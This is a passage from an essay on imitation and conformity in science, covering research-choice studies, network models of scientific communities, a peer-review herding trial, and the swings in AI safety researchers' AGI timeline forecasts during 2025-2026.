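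Research may have both kinds of newcomer. A new doctoral student may have little idea how good they are at choosing problems, whereas someone who has just left a company laboratory with unpublished results may know that their information is better than most people's. The theories predict that the student will conform and the former company researcher will be bold, though both are new to the field.

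Bold stock analysts were more accurate than cautious ones, while the bold economists in Lamont's study were less accurate. Analysts can learn things about one company that few others know, but most economic forecasters study the same national statistics, so they have less private knowledge to justify an unusual forecast. It therefore matters whether a dissenting researcher has seen something that others have not, and seniority is a poor guide to that.

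### What a small field would have to record

The test of fund managers' careers would be hard to repeat in a research community. It would require records of each research leader's choice of agenda, experience, and later jobs and grants, as well as a measure of the work's quality that doesn't depend on its popularity. Funds report returns every month, but a research agenda may have no result for years, and the people who judge its quality may already have opinions about it.

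Research fields also have too few leaders to test whether dissenters are more likely to lose their posts. Suppose that dissent raised a research leader's yearly chance of losing a post from 15.5 to 20 per cent, about the effect that Chevalier and Ellison found among unsuccessful 35-year-olds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need roughly 1,130 yearly observations of dissenters and as many of conformists. A field with 100 research leaders, half of them dissenters, would take more than 22 years to provide that many observations.

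Comparing public and anonymous views is much more practical. A survey could randomly assign people to answer the same questions under their own names or anonymously. With 150 people in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about 16 percentage points. Anonymity is hard to protect in a small field, though, because a job title, an employer and a few opinions may identify someone. Respondents could instead toss a coin in private, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully otherwise. If 70 per cent answer "yes" when asked whether they doubt the main agenda, about 40 per cent really do. This method needs more respondents to reach the same precision.

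A good test of what happens when people publish their reasons would compare groups that started doing so with similar groups that did not. Open Philanthropy made the opposite change in 2016, when it stopped writing in detail about every grant. A researcher could check whether other funders' choices followed its grants more closely afterwards, but the field was also growing and changing in many other ways.

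Testing for fragility requires the dates of decisions and a piece of contrary news whose strength can be judged independently of the field's reaction. Announcement dates are a poor substitute for decision dates, because a team may decide months before it publishes. Decision dates would also help to separate early movers from late ones, but only with a record of what each group knew when it decided, including unpublished experiments. Internal memos or forecasts written before the decision would be better evidence than interviews held afterwards, when people already know which choice became popular.

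To compare the harm of failing alone with the harm of failing alongside others, we would need to know what happened to people after both kinds of failure. People who failed alone are harder to find. If a funder rejected their next application, they may have left the field, and a public grant database would not show that they had applied. The comparison would need the funder's records of rejected applications as well as its grants.

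## What is known about imitation in science

AI safety is too small a field for the tests that economists ran on fund managers, but larger sciences have millions of papers to study. These papers show what scientists chose to work on, and citations show how much attention the work got from colleagues. The papers rarely show why scientists made those choices, so philosophers have used models to work out how different motives would affect a research community.

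### Credit for being first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, a convention that philosophers call the priority rule. In 1990 Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit may divide their efforts better than scientists who all pursue the most promising theory. In 2003 Michael Strevens based a similar argument on the priority rule.

Suppose ten laboratories want to solve a problem. One approach has a 60 per cent chance of being right, another has a 20 per cent chance, and at most one is right. Every laboratory that takes the right approach will solve the problem, and each is equally likely to do so first. If all ten take the likelier approach, the field has a 60 per cent chance of solving the problem and each laboratory has a 6 per cent chance of solving it first.

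A laboratory that switched to the other approach would have it to itself and could expect 0.20. A second laboratory would gain by joining it, because it could expect 0.10 there and only 0.067 as one of nine on the likelier approach, but a third would not gain by switching. Eight laboratories therefore work on the likelier approach and two on the other, and the field's chance of success rises to 80 per cent, although no laboratory set out to improve it.

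This is the reverse of a payoff complementarity, because each approach becomes less attractive as more laboratories join it. But a funder that prefers to back probable successes can cancel the effect. If it gives each laboratory on the likelier approach a grant worth 0.15 of a discovery, a laboratory working alongside nine others can expect 0.21, which is more than the 0.20 it could expect by leaving. All ten therefore stay, and the field's chance of success falls back to 60 per cent. The laboratories cluster even though they are not learning from one another's choices or worrying about how able they look.

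The priority rule also gives laboratories less incentive to pursue an unpopular approach when nobody will know for years which approach was right, because they have to pay their staff in the meantime.

### Why most research stays close to what is known

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) measured how often biomedical scientists study new chemicals or new pairs of chemicals. They built a network from 6,455,756 abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, and linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in one article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links in new articles repeated a previously published pair. Another 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical new to the network.

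These shares hardly changed, even though untried pairs outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Most untried pairs are probably worthless, but scientists do not seem to have responded to the growing choice.

Articles with only known pairs of chemicals averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new pair 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But these averages cover only projects that ended in a publication. If a conventional project succeeds 80 per cent of the time, one that tests a new pair would have to succeed 61 per cent of the time to earn as many citations on average, and one with a new chemical 52 per cent. Foster and colleagues thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often. A scientist who wanted only citations would therefore do best to keep to known pairs.

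Scientists take somewhat more risk than the expected citations would justify, and Foster and colleagues think the hope of exceptional recognition explains it. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had introduced new chemicals and new combinations of chemicals more often than other scientists.

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues used millions of articles to estimate how scientists typically choose topics, then compared that strategy with alternatives by simulation. Scientists tended to work on well-connected molecules and their near neighbours, and this caution slowed discovery, especially in mature fields. Ball reports in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that the preference for central molecules grew stronger between 1976 and 2010.

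Imitating other scientists' choice of drugs made sense at first, because a popular drug was more likely than a neglected one to prove useful in a new setting (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018, *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*). It became a problem later, when scientists had tried most of the promising combinations. Groups often did not publish failed experiments, so other groups repeated them.

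This resembles an informational cascade in that research groups could see which molecules others worked on but not the disappointing results. However, scientists in a cascade ignore their own evidence, whereas these groups ran the experiments and left the results unpublished. The publication records also do not show whether groups chose popular molecules because others had or because they independently judged them promising.

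Career concerns offer another explanation. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the example of a young researcher who has to publish often and so favours incremental experiments that journals are likelier to accept. Such a researcher need not be hiding a bad signal, as Ben was when he copied Anna. They may have no opinion about the popular topic's prospects and simply need results by a certain date. (AI tools may add to the pull, since they too favour established fields, according to FQxI's *Risky Business*.)

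The data also make scientists look less adventurous than they are. A link means only that two chemicals appeared in the same article. As Ball notes, a chemist who works out how a known drug acts has learned something useful without adding a link.

Scientists who work closely together can also repeat one another's mistakes. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with a large, partly automated experiment. Claims were less likely to hold up when they came from communities in which a few scientists collaborated on several of the papers. According to Wu and colleagues, members of these communities had relied on the same literature, methods and staff.

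Researchers can make the same errors without any of them copying a conclusion. Reputational herding is more likely when this happens, though, because blame is easier to share when capable people make the same mistakes.

### The cost of changing field

Scientists who move to a new topic may also lose influence. Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and his colleagues found that, in both science and technology, the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. They call this the pivot penalty.

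In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praised the study's data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and to other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. If the rewards of pivoting arrive late, a count of early citations will overstate the penalty.

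Scientists face a penalty for changing discipline even before they have established a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral programmes are less likely to admit applicants who want to change discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage.

Admissions committees could be wrong to doubt these applicants, but those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The applicants may lack training that their rivals have, and a committee that rejects them for that reason is judging their preparation rather than engaging in reputational herding.

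Staying too close to familiar work also has a disadvantage. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, studied more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and former students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured how far apart a pair's research was by tracing connections between papers that other authors had cited together. In all three fields, the students with the most citations over their careers had moved a moderate distance from their mentors' research, while those who stayed very close or moved very far had fewer.

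Former students found it hardest to outdo their mentors on the mentors' main topics. In chemistry, about 37 per cent had more impact than their mentor on the mentor's secondary topics only, 1 per cent on the main topics only, and about 2 per cent on both. The most successful students often began in a mentor's secondary area and later started their own topics.

The advantage of moderate independence is probably smaller, or at least riskier, than these figures suggest. The scientists in the data had published at least 20 articles, and the analysis of long-term impact covered careers of at least 30 years, so people who became independent and then had to leave science are missing. Students who chose moderate independence may also have been more able to begin with, so the data cannot show that it caused their success.

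None of this measures imitation directly, but it helps explain why scientists don't change topic every time someone publishes a promising result. Many scientists will switch at once only if something outweighs the penalty for switching. Moving together might lower that penalty, because colleagues who made the same move can vouch for one another, much as the writers of recommendation letters did for applicants.

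### When slower communication helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model by the economists Bala and Goyal to study how communication affects a scientific community's beliefs. Each laboratory chooses between two methods, one slightly better than the other. It tests whichever method it currently thinks is better, shares its results with the laboratories it is connected to, and uses Bayes's rule to update its beliefs on all the results it sees. In the model, no laboratory hides evidence or cares about reputation.

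Suppose ten laboratories know that an old method works half the time. Their experience of a new method is equivalent to three successes and two failures, so they expect it to work 60 per cent of the time. One of them tries the new method five times and has only one success. Its total is now four successes and six failures, a success rate of 40 per cent.

If all ten laboratories hear about this result, all ten return to the old method and produce no more evidence about the new one, so they never learn that the result was bad luck. If the laboratories are arranged in a ring and each hears only from its two neighbours, three give up and seven go on testing. Their results can eventually bring the other three back to the new method. Zollman called this benefit transient diversity, meaning that a community keeps testing several options long enough to learn which is best.

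Bad luck of this kind is common when the methods are nearly equal and the tests are small. If the better method works 55 per cent of the time, five trials will show more failures than successes 41 per cent of the time, and 50 trials will do so about 20 per cent of the time. If the better method works 70 per cent of the time, the figure for five trials is 16 per cent.

In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the models with a wider range of settings and found that sparse communication was an advantage mainly when the problem was hard, for example because the methods were almost equally good and each laboratory had little data. On easier problems, more communication did no harm and helped the community reach the answer sooner. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, also found only minor differences between networks when the pressure to conform was very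 low, although fully connected groups were somewhat less likely than others to settle on the better method.

People who share results seem to explore less. Wu and colleagues describe a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani in which 733 programmers competed to write an algorithm for comparing genetic sequences. Some could see and reuse one another's intermediate solutions, and they concentrated on the most successful ones. Others worked without communicating and tried a much wider range of approaches. The programmers who shared solutions got better results, but the problem was relatively simple, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the outcome might be reversed for a complex one.

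Publishing test results can break a cascade, but it would not help the laboratories in Zollman's model, which already publish everything. An unlucky result misleads them because they all believe it at once. They need someone to keep testing the unpopular method. In AI safety, the danger is greatest when laboratories compare broad agendas, because they have so little evidence that one early disappointment could mislead everyone.

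### Conforming for its own sake

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, had his students wash their hands before attending births. About 10 per cent of the mothers in his clinic had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in a neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives. Deaths fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice.

Weatherall and O'Connor suspect that conformity contributed to this, though they acknowledge that the doctors may simply have found his theory implausible or thought him a quack. To see what conformity could do, they added it to Zollman's model. A scientist in their model values method A at

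k(a − b) + the estimated success rate of A,

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours currently using A and B, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. The scientist values method B in the same way and chooses whichever scores higher.

Suppose a scientist has nine neighbours who all use method A. To switch to B, the scientist must believe that B's success rate exceeds A's by more than 18k. If k is 0.0005, a difference of one percentage point is enough. If k is 0.1, the difference would have to exceed 180 percentage points, so no evidence could persuade the scientist to switch. If A works 50 per cent of the time and B 55 per cent, a fully connected group of ten that has settled on A will keep using it whenever k is above about 0.003, even if every member knows that B is better.

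Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten scientists in randomly drawn networks, with these success rates and five trials per scientist in each round. The groups settled on the better method 96 per cent of the time when k was 0.0005, but only 55 per cent of the time when k was 0.1.

Conformity did more harm when groups had more methods to choose from. When k was 0.5 and one method out of five was better than the rest, groups found it 19 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88 per cent of the time.

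Agreement in these groups was often superficial. When k was 1, all members behaved alike in 99 per cent of the simulations, but they all believed in what they were doing in only about 16 per cent. Some scientists knew which method was better but did not use it. Because they never tested it, their neighbours got no evidence about it from them, so a wish to conform in behaviour can leave other people with false beliefs.

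The shape of the network mattered much more once scientists wanted to conform. When k was 0.1, a ring of ten scientists settled on the better method 87 per cent of the time. Adding one central member connected to everybody reduced this to 57 per cent. In a ring, a scientist at the boundary between the two methods has one neighbour using each, so the pressures to conform cancel and the scientist follows the evidence. The central member, who has the most influence on others, is also under the most pressure to agree with them.

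Two tightly knit groups joined by a single link often settled on different methods. The member with the link learned that the other group's method was better but kept using their own group's, so the rest of the group never saw the better method tested.

Conformity occasionally helped. In a ring network, it could take a quarter or more off the time needed for everyone to adopt the better method. In a separate model, Zollman found that people who could see only one another's opinions often did better by adopting the majority opinion, because that pooled their independent evidence. But the scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's model share their data, so they gain little by copying choices.

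Their results depend on the strength of conformity, which nobody has measured in a real research community. They also assume that scientists conform equally to everyone they exchange data with, whereas a real scientist may read widely but care about the approval of only a few colleagues. The direction of the effect was much the same in nearly all their simulations, so it deserves more confidence than any of the percentages.

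Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists most resemble researchers who fear punishment for dissent or simply like to agree. Their conformity is neither an informational cascade nor reputational herding, because they infer nothing from their neighbours' choices and no employer is judging their ability. When the scientists occasionally acted on their own beliefs regardless of their neighbours, the harmful agreements became less stable, and with enough such experiments the groups usually came to hold accurate beliefs.

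### Who speaks first in peer review

Peer review gives researchers an unusual chance to study influence among scientists, because reviewers write down their opinions before they discuss a paper, and those opinions do change afterwards. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues cite a randomised study by Teplitskiy and colleagues that found a strong social influence on experts' evaluations. They also describe an experiment by Hofer and colleagues on reviews of the quality of medical care. Two reviewers who discussed a case agreed more afterwards, but they agreed with reviewers from other pairs no more than before. If discussion had led each pair closer to the right answer, agreement between pairs should also have increased.

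*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi et al., 2020) reports a trial designed to isolate the first speaker's influence. The trial took place at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and focused on borderline papers whose reviewers had given different scores. For half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then the least favourable one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

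The organisers approached both reviewers because many reviewers never join the discussion. At another large conference in 2016, reviewers posted a message for only 30 per cent of the 13,674 paper-reviewer pairs. If the organisers had approached only the opening speaker, favourable reviewers would have taken part more often in one half of the trial and critical ones in the other, so acceptance rates could have differed without any herding.

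With this design, a higher acceptance rate for papers whose discussion was opened by a favourable reviewer would mean that the first speaker had swayed the decision. Equal rates would count against an effect of speaking order, but reviewers could still have influenced one another through their written reviews, which everyone was expected to read in both halves of the trial.

A gap in acceptance rates also could not show why reviewers had followed the first speaker. They might have found the argument informative, or they might have been reluctant to look foolish in front of the area chair, the senior scientist who oversees the discussion. Asking some reviewers for their final scores in confidence, or surveying them anonymously, would help distinguish these explanations.

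## Forecasts of advanced AI and the strategies built on them

AI safety groups plan around their forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human experts, known as timelines. A programme that needs ten years to produce results is a poor choice for a group that expects such AI in three. People readily adopt one another's timelines because few have time to make their own and nobody will know for years who was right. Between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026, timelines across the field shortened, then lengthened, then shortened again.

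Most forecasters predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can, but forecasters define it differently, so a change in one person's predicted date is more informative than a difference between two people's.

### Three swings in two years

The first swing began with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company knew how to build AGI. Rob Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity.

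In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Millions of people read it or watched videos about it. That November the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Readers who took the title as the forecast therefore came away with an earlier date than the group's medians.

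Opinion swung the other way in the second half of 2025. Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Many people had hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected arrival of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

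Some of the disappointment arose because AI progress, though faster than before, was slower than optimists had hoped. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that this length would reach eight hours by August 2025. It was still shorter than that, although it was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 210 days historically.

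After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, thousands of programmers found in December 2025 that they could leave it to finish substantial projects alone. Wiblin was still researching an explanation of why timelines had lengthened, which he recorded in late January. By July, his own timelines had shortened by about a year, and he described that explanation as possibly the "worst-timed thing I've ever published" in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had also moved its forecasts to earlier dates (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

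A larger revision followed in November 2026. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed its development. Three days after that, the influential podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

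| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AGI | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
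| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | At least the better part of a decade away (earlier in 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |

### What organisations did about it

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but also advised people on many others. In April 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would focus on AGI and do little or no research on careers in unrelated areas. Its main reason was that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and listed questions for other organisations considering a similar change.

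A month before this decision, 80,000 Hours had published a long article by Benjamin Todd arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The forecast behind the decision therefore came partly from the organisation's own examination of the arguments, although its staff were reading the same news and writers as everyone else.

When timelines lengthened, 80,000 Hours kept its strategy but changed the wording. After January 2026 it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" and said it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. By then other forecasters' timelines were already getting shorter again.

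People working on AI governance also reconsidered their plans in early 2025. One of them argued in a widely discussed essay that recent events had made many governance strategies obsolete, and that people should give much less weight to plans that needed several years. The essay favoured public communication and jobs at the leading AI companies. But it also cited Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, capable models, either of which could have disrupted governance plans even if people had not changed their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. A critic later replied that many of its claims had held up poorly over the following year, since researchers outside the companies now seemed mostly better placed than those inside.

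After the 2026 swing, some people changed their minds about slowing AI down. Wiblin had declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in July 2026 he called for limits on dangerous research practices. Coefficient Giving then announced the urgent expansion of its grants described earlier, and in November Lifland and colleagues urged the whole industry to pause or slow down.

Strategies therefore changed when timelines became shorter, but hardly changed back when they became longer. Imitation is not needed to explain this. Suppose a group can run a slow project, worth 10 points if AGI takes more than five years and nothing if it arrives sooner, or a quick project worth 6 points either way. If p is the chance that AGI arrives within five years, the slow project is worth

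10(1 − p),

so the quick one is better when p is above 0.4. If changing projects costs 1 point, a group with a slow project will switch only when p rises above 0.5, and will switch back only when p falls below 0.3. A group whose estimate goes from 35 per cent to 55 and back to 40 changes course once, on the way up.

The same news could push several such groups past 50 per cent at once, as in the earlier example of a common shock.

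### Ten forecasters or a hundred?

The groups might still have got their estimates from one another. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (October 2022) warned that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. This would make people too confident and cause circles of people who talked to one another to converge for no good reason.

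Treating repeated forecasts as independent could make people much too confident. Suppose ten forecasters make independent errors of typically six years, and ten people repeat each forecast. The average of those 100 people's forecasts will typically be wrong by about 1.9 years. Someone who thinks all 100 made their own forecasts will expect an error of about 0.6 years, less than a third as large.

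A reader replied to Clarke that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why they thought so, they said that clever people they trusted had told them, and those people cited Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later. Deferring to a well-informed source had worked, but the dozen people had supplied no evidence beyond Hassabis's opinion.

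*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports Clarke's survey of users of two websites popular with people in AI safety. The 91 respondents named the three people to whom they deferred most. They most often named themselves, meaning that they relied on their own judgement, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving more weight to first choices than to third choices changed the order slightly but not the general pattern.

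Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because he thought their views depended on similar assumptions, and he named the group after Open Philanthropy. He attached no importance to the label, but Open Philanthropy was also the field's largest funder. A grantee might have adopted Cotra's timelines because it found her argument convincing or because it wanted to agree with its funder, and its forecast would look the same either way.

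The survey found less deference than Clarke had expected, and more variety in whom people deferred to. But anyone could take part, and people with independent views may have been more eager to respond, partly because having such views is prestigious. One reader suggested that the survey showed only whom people say they defer to. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names were themselves deferring to the popular ones. These problems suggest that the survey understated deference. It also took place before any of the three swings, so it cannot show who followed whom in 2025 or 2026.

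The most popular forecasters were also influenced by other people. When Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations rather than to events. Conversations can convey good arguments as well as opinions, so she was not necessarily deferring to others. Still, some of the people who cited her may have been citing their own circle's views.

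### Is the consensus real?

In November 2025, *The problem of graceful deference* applied a similar criticism to the whole field. It said that people trying to reduce extinction risks were directing most of their resources on the assumption that AGI was less than a decade away, and called this consensus "somewhat overconfident" and "somewhat unreal". The author thought that many people held this belief without a clear reason they would defend in a debate, except that everyone else seemed to hold it.

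The author recalled that in 2016, when asked why they were working on decision theory, they would explain how it might help to control advanced AI. This was true, but their main reasons were that Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, was working on it and that it seemed interesting. If this is common, a forecaster's stated reasons can be sincere and correct without being what convinced them.

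Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on the subject, replied that people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions themselves, and that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time. Others in similar discussions have said that it is normal to learn an argument from someone else, and that most people check it before accepting it. Nobody in these exchanges had measured how often people check, so the claim that the consensus is partly unreal is plausible but untested.

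A survey of people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026 raised the same question. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, and half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, had sent them memos by leading figures who held those views, and had then presented the results as what the field's leaders believed. The organisers agreed that the group was selected but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied, because many people had probably answered before reading them.

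The memos that the critic mentioned were about the danger of people using AI to seize power. They could have influenced the 73 per cent who wanted more resources for that problem, but would have had less effect on the dates. The choice of guests could easily have influenced both, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of preventing its dangers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, half of the answers for a somewhat broader milestone fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. Some of the gap between the forecasts reflects more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

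The invitation list does not fully explain the attendees' median forecast of 2033, because the forecast on Metaculus, where anyone can take part, had reached November 2033 at about the same time. The two groups may well have been reading the same authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

### News that everyone could see

People who changed their timelines mostly cited public events, such as a new model, a disappointing one or a METR measurement. Those who had disagreed beforehand cited the same events, as one would expect after a common shock.

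The METR report was a large surprise even to people with short timelines. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had allowed a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, which is what Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to imply. Suppose somebody had thought a fast scenario 20 per cent likely, and that the chance of such a speed-up by November was 30 per cent in the fast scenario and 4 per cent in a slower one. Seeing it happen would raise the probability of the fast scenario to

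(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.65.

A person could therefore change their mind sharply without copying anyone. But the calculation assumes METR's estimate was exact, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, everyone who relied on the report has made the same mistake.

Many forecasters had depended on METR before. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025) criticised the attention given to METR's measure of task length, then the main input to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, and complained of "widely shared yet largely unwarranted confidence". Kokotajlo had already answered a similar criticism by saying that he and his co-authors had almost finished the scenario before METR published the measure, but the AI Futures Project later built a forecasting model on it.

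The group acknowledged the weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), writing that nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation of coding. The update added two other methods, one extrapolating how much AI was speeding up programmers and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The forecast timelines became only slightly shorter, which suggests that the earlier forecasts had not depended heavily on METR's measure.

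In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged his own forecasts better than most, but his figures for AI's abilities at the end of 2026 were also too cautious.

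Forecasts by people in AI safety did not turn out too fast, and they were closer to the truth than outsiders' forecasts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they had merely talked one another into short timelines. It does not prove that each person reached their view independently, since people can copy a correct answer from one another. It also does not show that AGI will arrive when anyone now expects, because Todd scored predictions about progress so far.

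### Who moved first, and who did not move

The first swing fits a mixture of news and imitation. Everyone could try o1, but the company leaders who spoke first had also seen unreleased models. They resembled the fashion leaders described earlier, though optimism also helped them raise money. According to the governance essay, nearly everyone its author knew with longer timelines had shortened them to less than five years, while the prediction markets had not moved dramatically in the preceding months. People who talk to one another had therefore moved more than people betting or competing for accuracy, as one would expect if some of the movement came from conversation.

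Social influence explains the late-2025 swing better than it explains the others, because AI was not slowing down and the reasons for pessimism came from a few people. Wiblin pointed out in July 2026 that, on an index combining about 40 benchmarks, progress had been two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, and that even on the least favourable reading there was no slowdown in late 2025. He had taken much of the argument about the cost of long reasoning from the researcher Toby Ord, and he recalled that Patel's interviews had dominated the industry's discussion that autumn. Some of those interviews suggested that AI could not do significant jobs until it learned continually from experience, as people do.

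Both arguments soon looked weaker. AI agents became useful in December without any visible progress on continual learning. Redwood Research later found that the cost of using AI for a task had stayed at around 3 per cent of the cost of hiring a person, and Wiblin withdrew much of what he had said on the subject.

Even so, this was not strictly an informational cascade, because Ord had published his reasoning and anyone could check it. It was closer to Zollman's model, in which the laboratories all saw the same unlucky result and gave up together. Many programmers also had their own evidence, having tried AI agents that autumn and found them unreliable.

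Private evidence mattered more in the reversal that followed. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, had dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Thousands of others tried them and reached the same conclusion, and a cascade is unlikely to survive when people can so easily test a claim for themselves. But they had tested only whether the agents were useful. Predicting a date for AGI from that required a further inference, which people could copy from one another.

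The changes of mind in November 2026 were partly connected. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working through significant parts of the essay with him. Anyone who counted that essay and the AI Futures Project's update as two independent verdicts on the METR report would be counting some of the same reasoning twice. Patel also gave reasons that did not depend on METR, including how quickly AI had begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

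Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the report should not have changed so many minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agreed with the direction of the updates but wrote that people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much AI was speeding up their work. Christiano, for instance, had written in March that there was no longer any measurable evidence that transformative AI was not coming soon.

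A group that waits for one visible report and then moves within two weeks looks fragile in the way a cascade is. But people may equally have had reasonable doubts about what the companies said of themselves, and METR may have been the first outsider able to check. An outside check on an interested party's claim is real evidence, even if the claim is old.

The people who disagreed in November had mostly moved as well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would surpass human experts in every field before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, much later than most of the forecasts above. But Patel had titled a 2025 interview with Erdil and a colleague "AGI is still 30 years away", and if that was a fair summary, Erdil's forecast had moved earlier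 by more than a decade. A common shock should produce this pattern, in which the same news moves people's forecasts in the same direction but they still disagree.

Erdil had worked with several colleagues associated with the research group Epoch AI, and together they developed long timelines and related views. Belonging to such a circle makes it easier to resist the majority, but its members can also defer to one another. Two circles with different forecasts therefore protect better against a shared mistake than one does, but they may provide far fewer independent opinions than they have members.

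There is little sign that reputational herding drove the swings. Wiblin and Todd publicly listed their own mistakes. Patel reversed his position in front of a large audience, having spent a year and a half arguing the more sceptical side, as he recalled in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. People who feared for their reputations would probably have been slower to do any of this.

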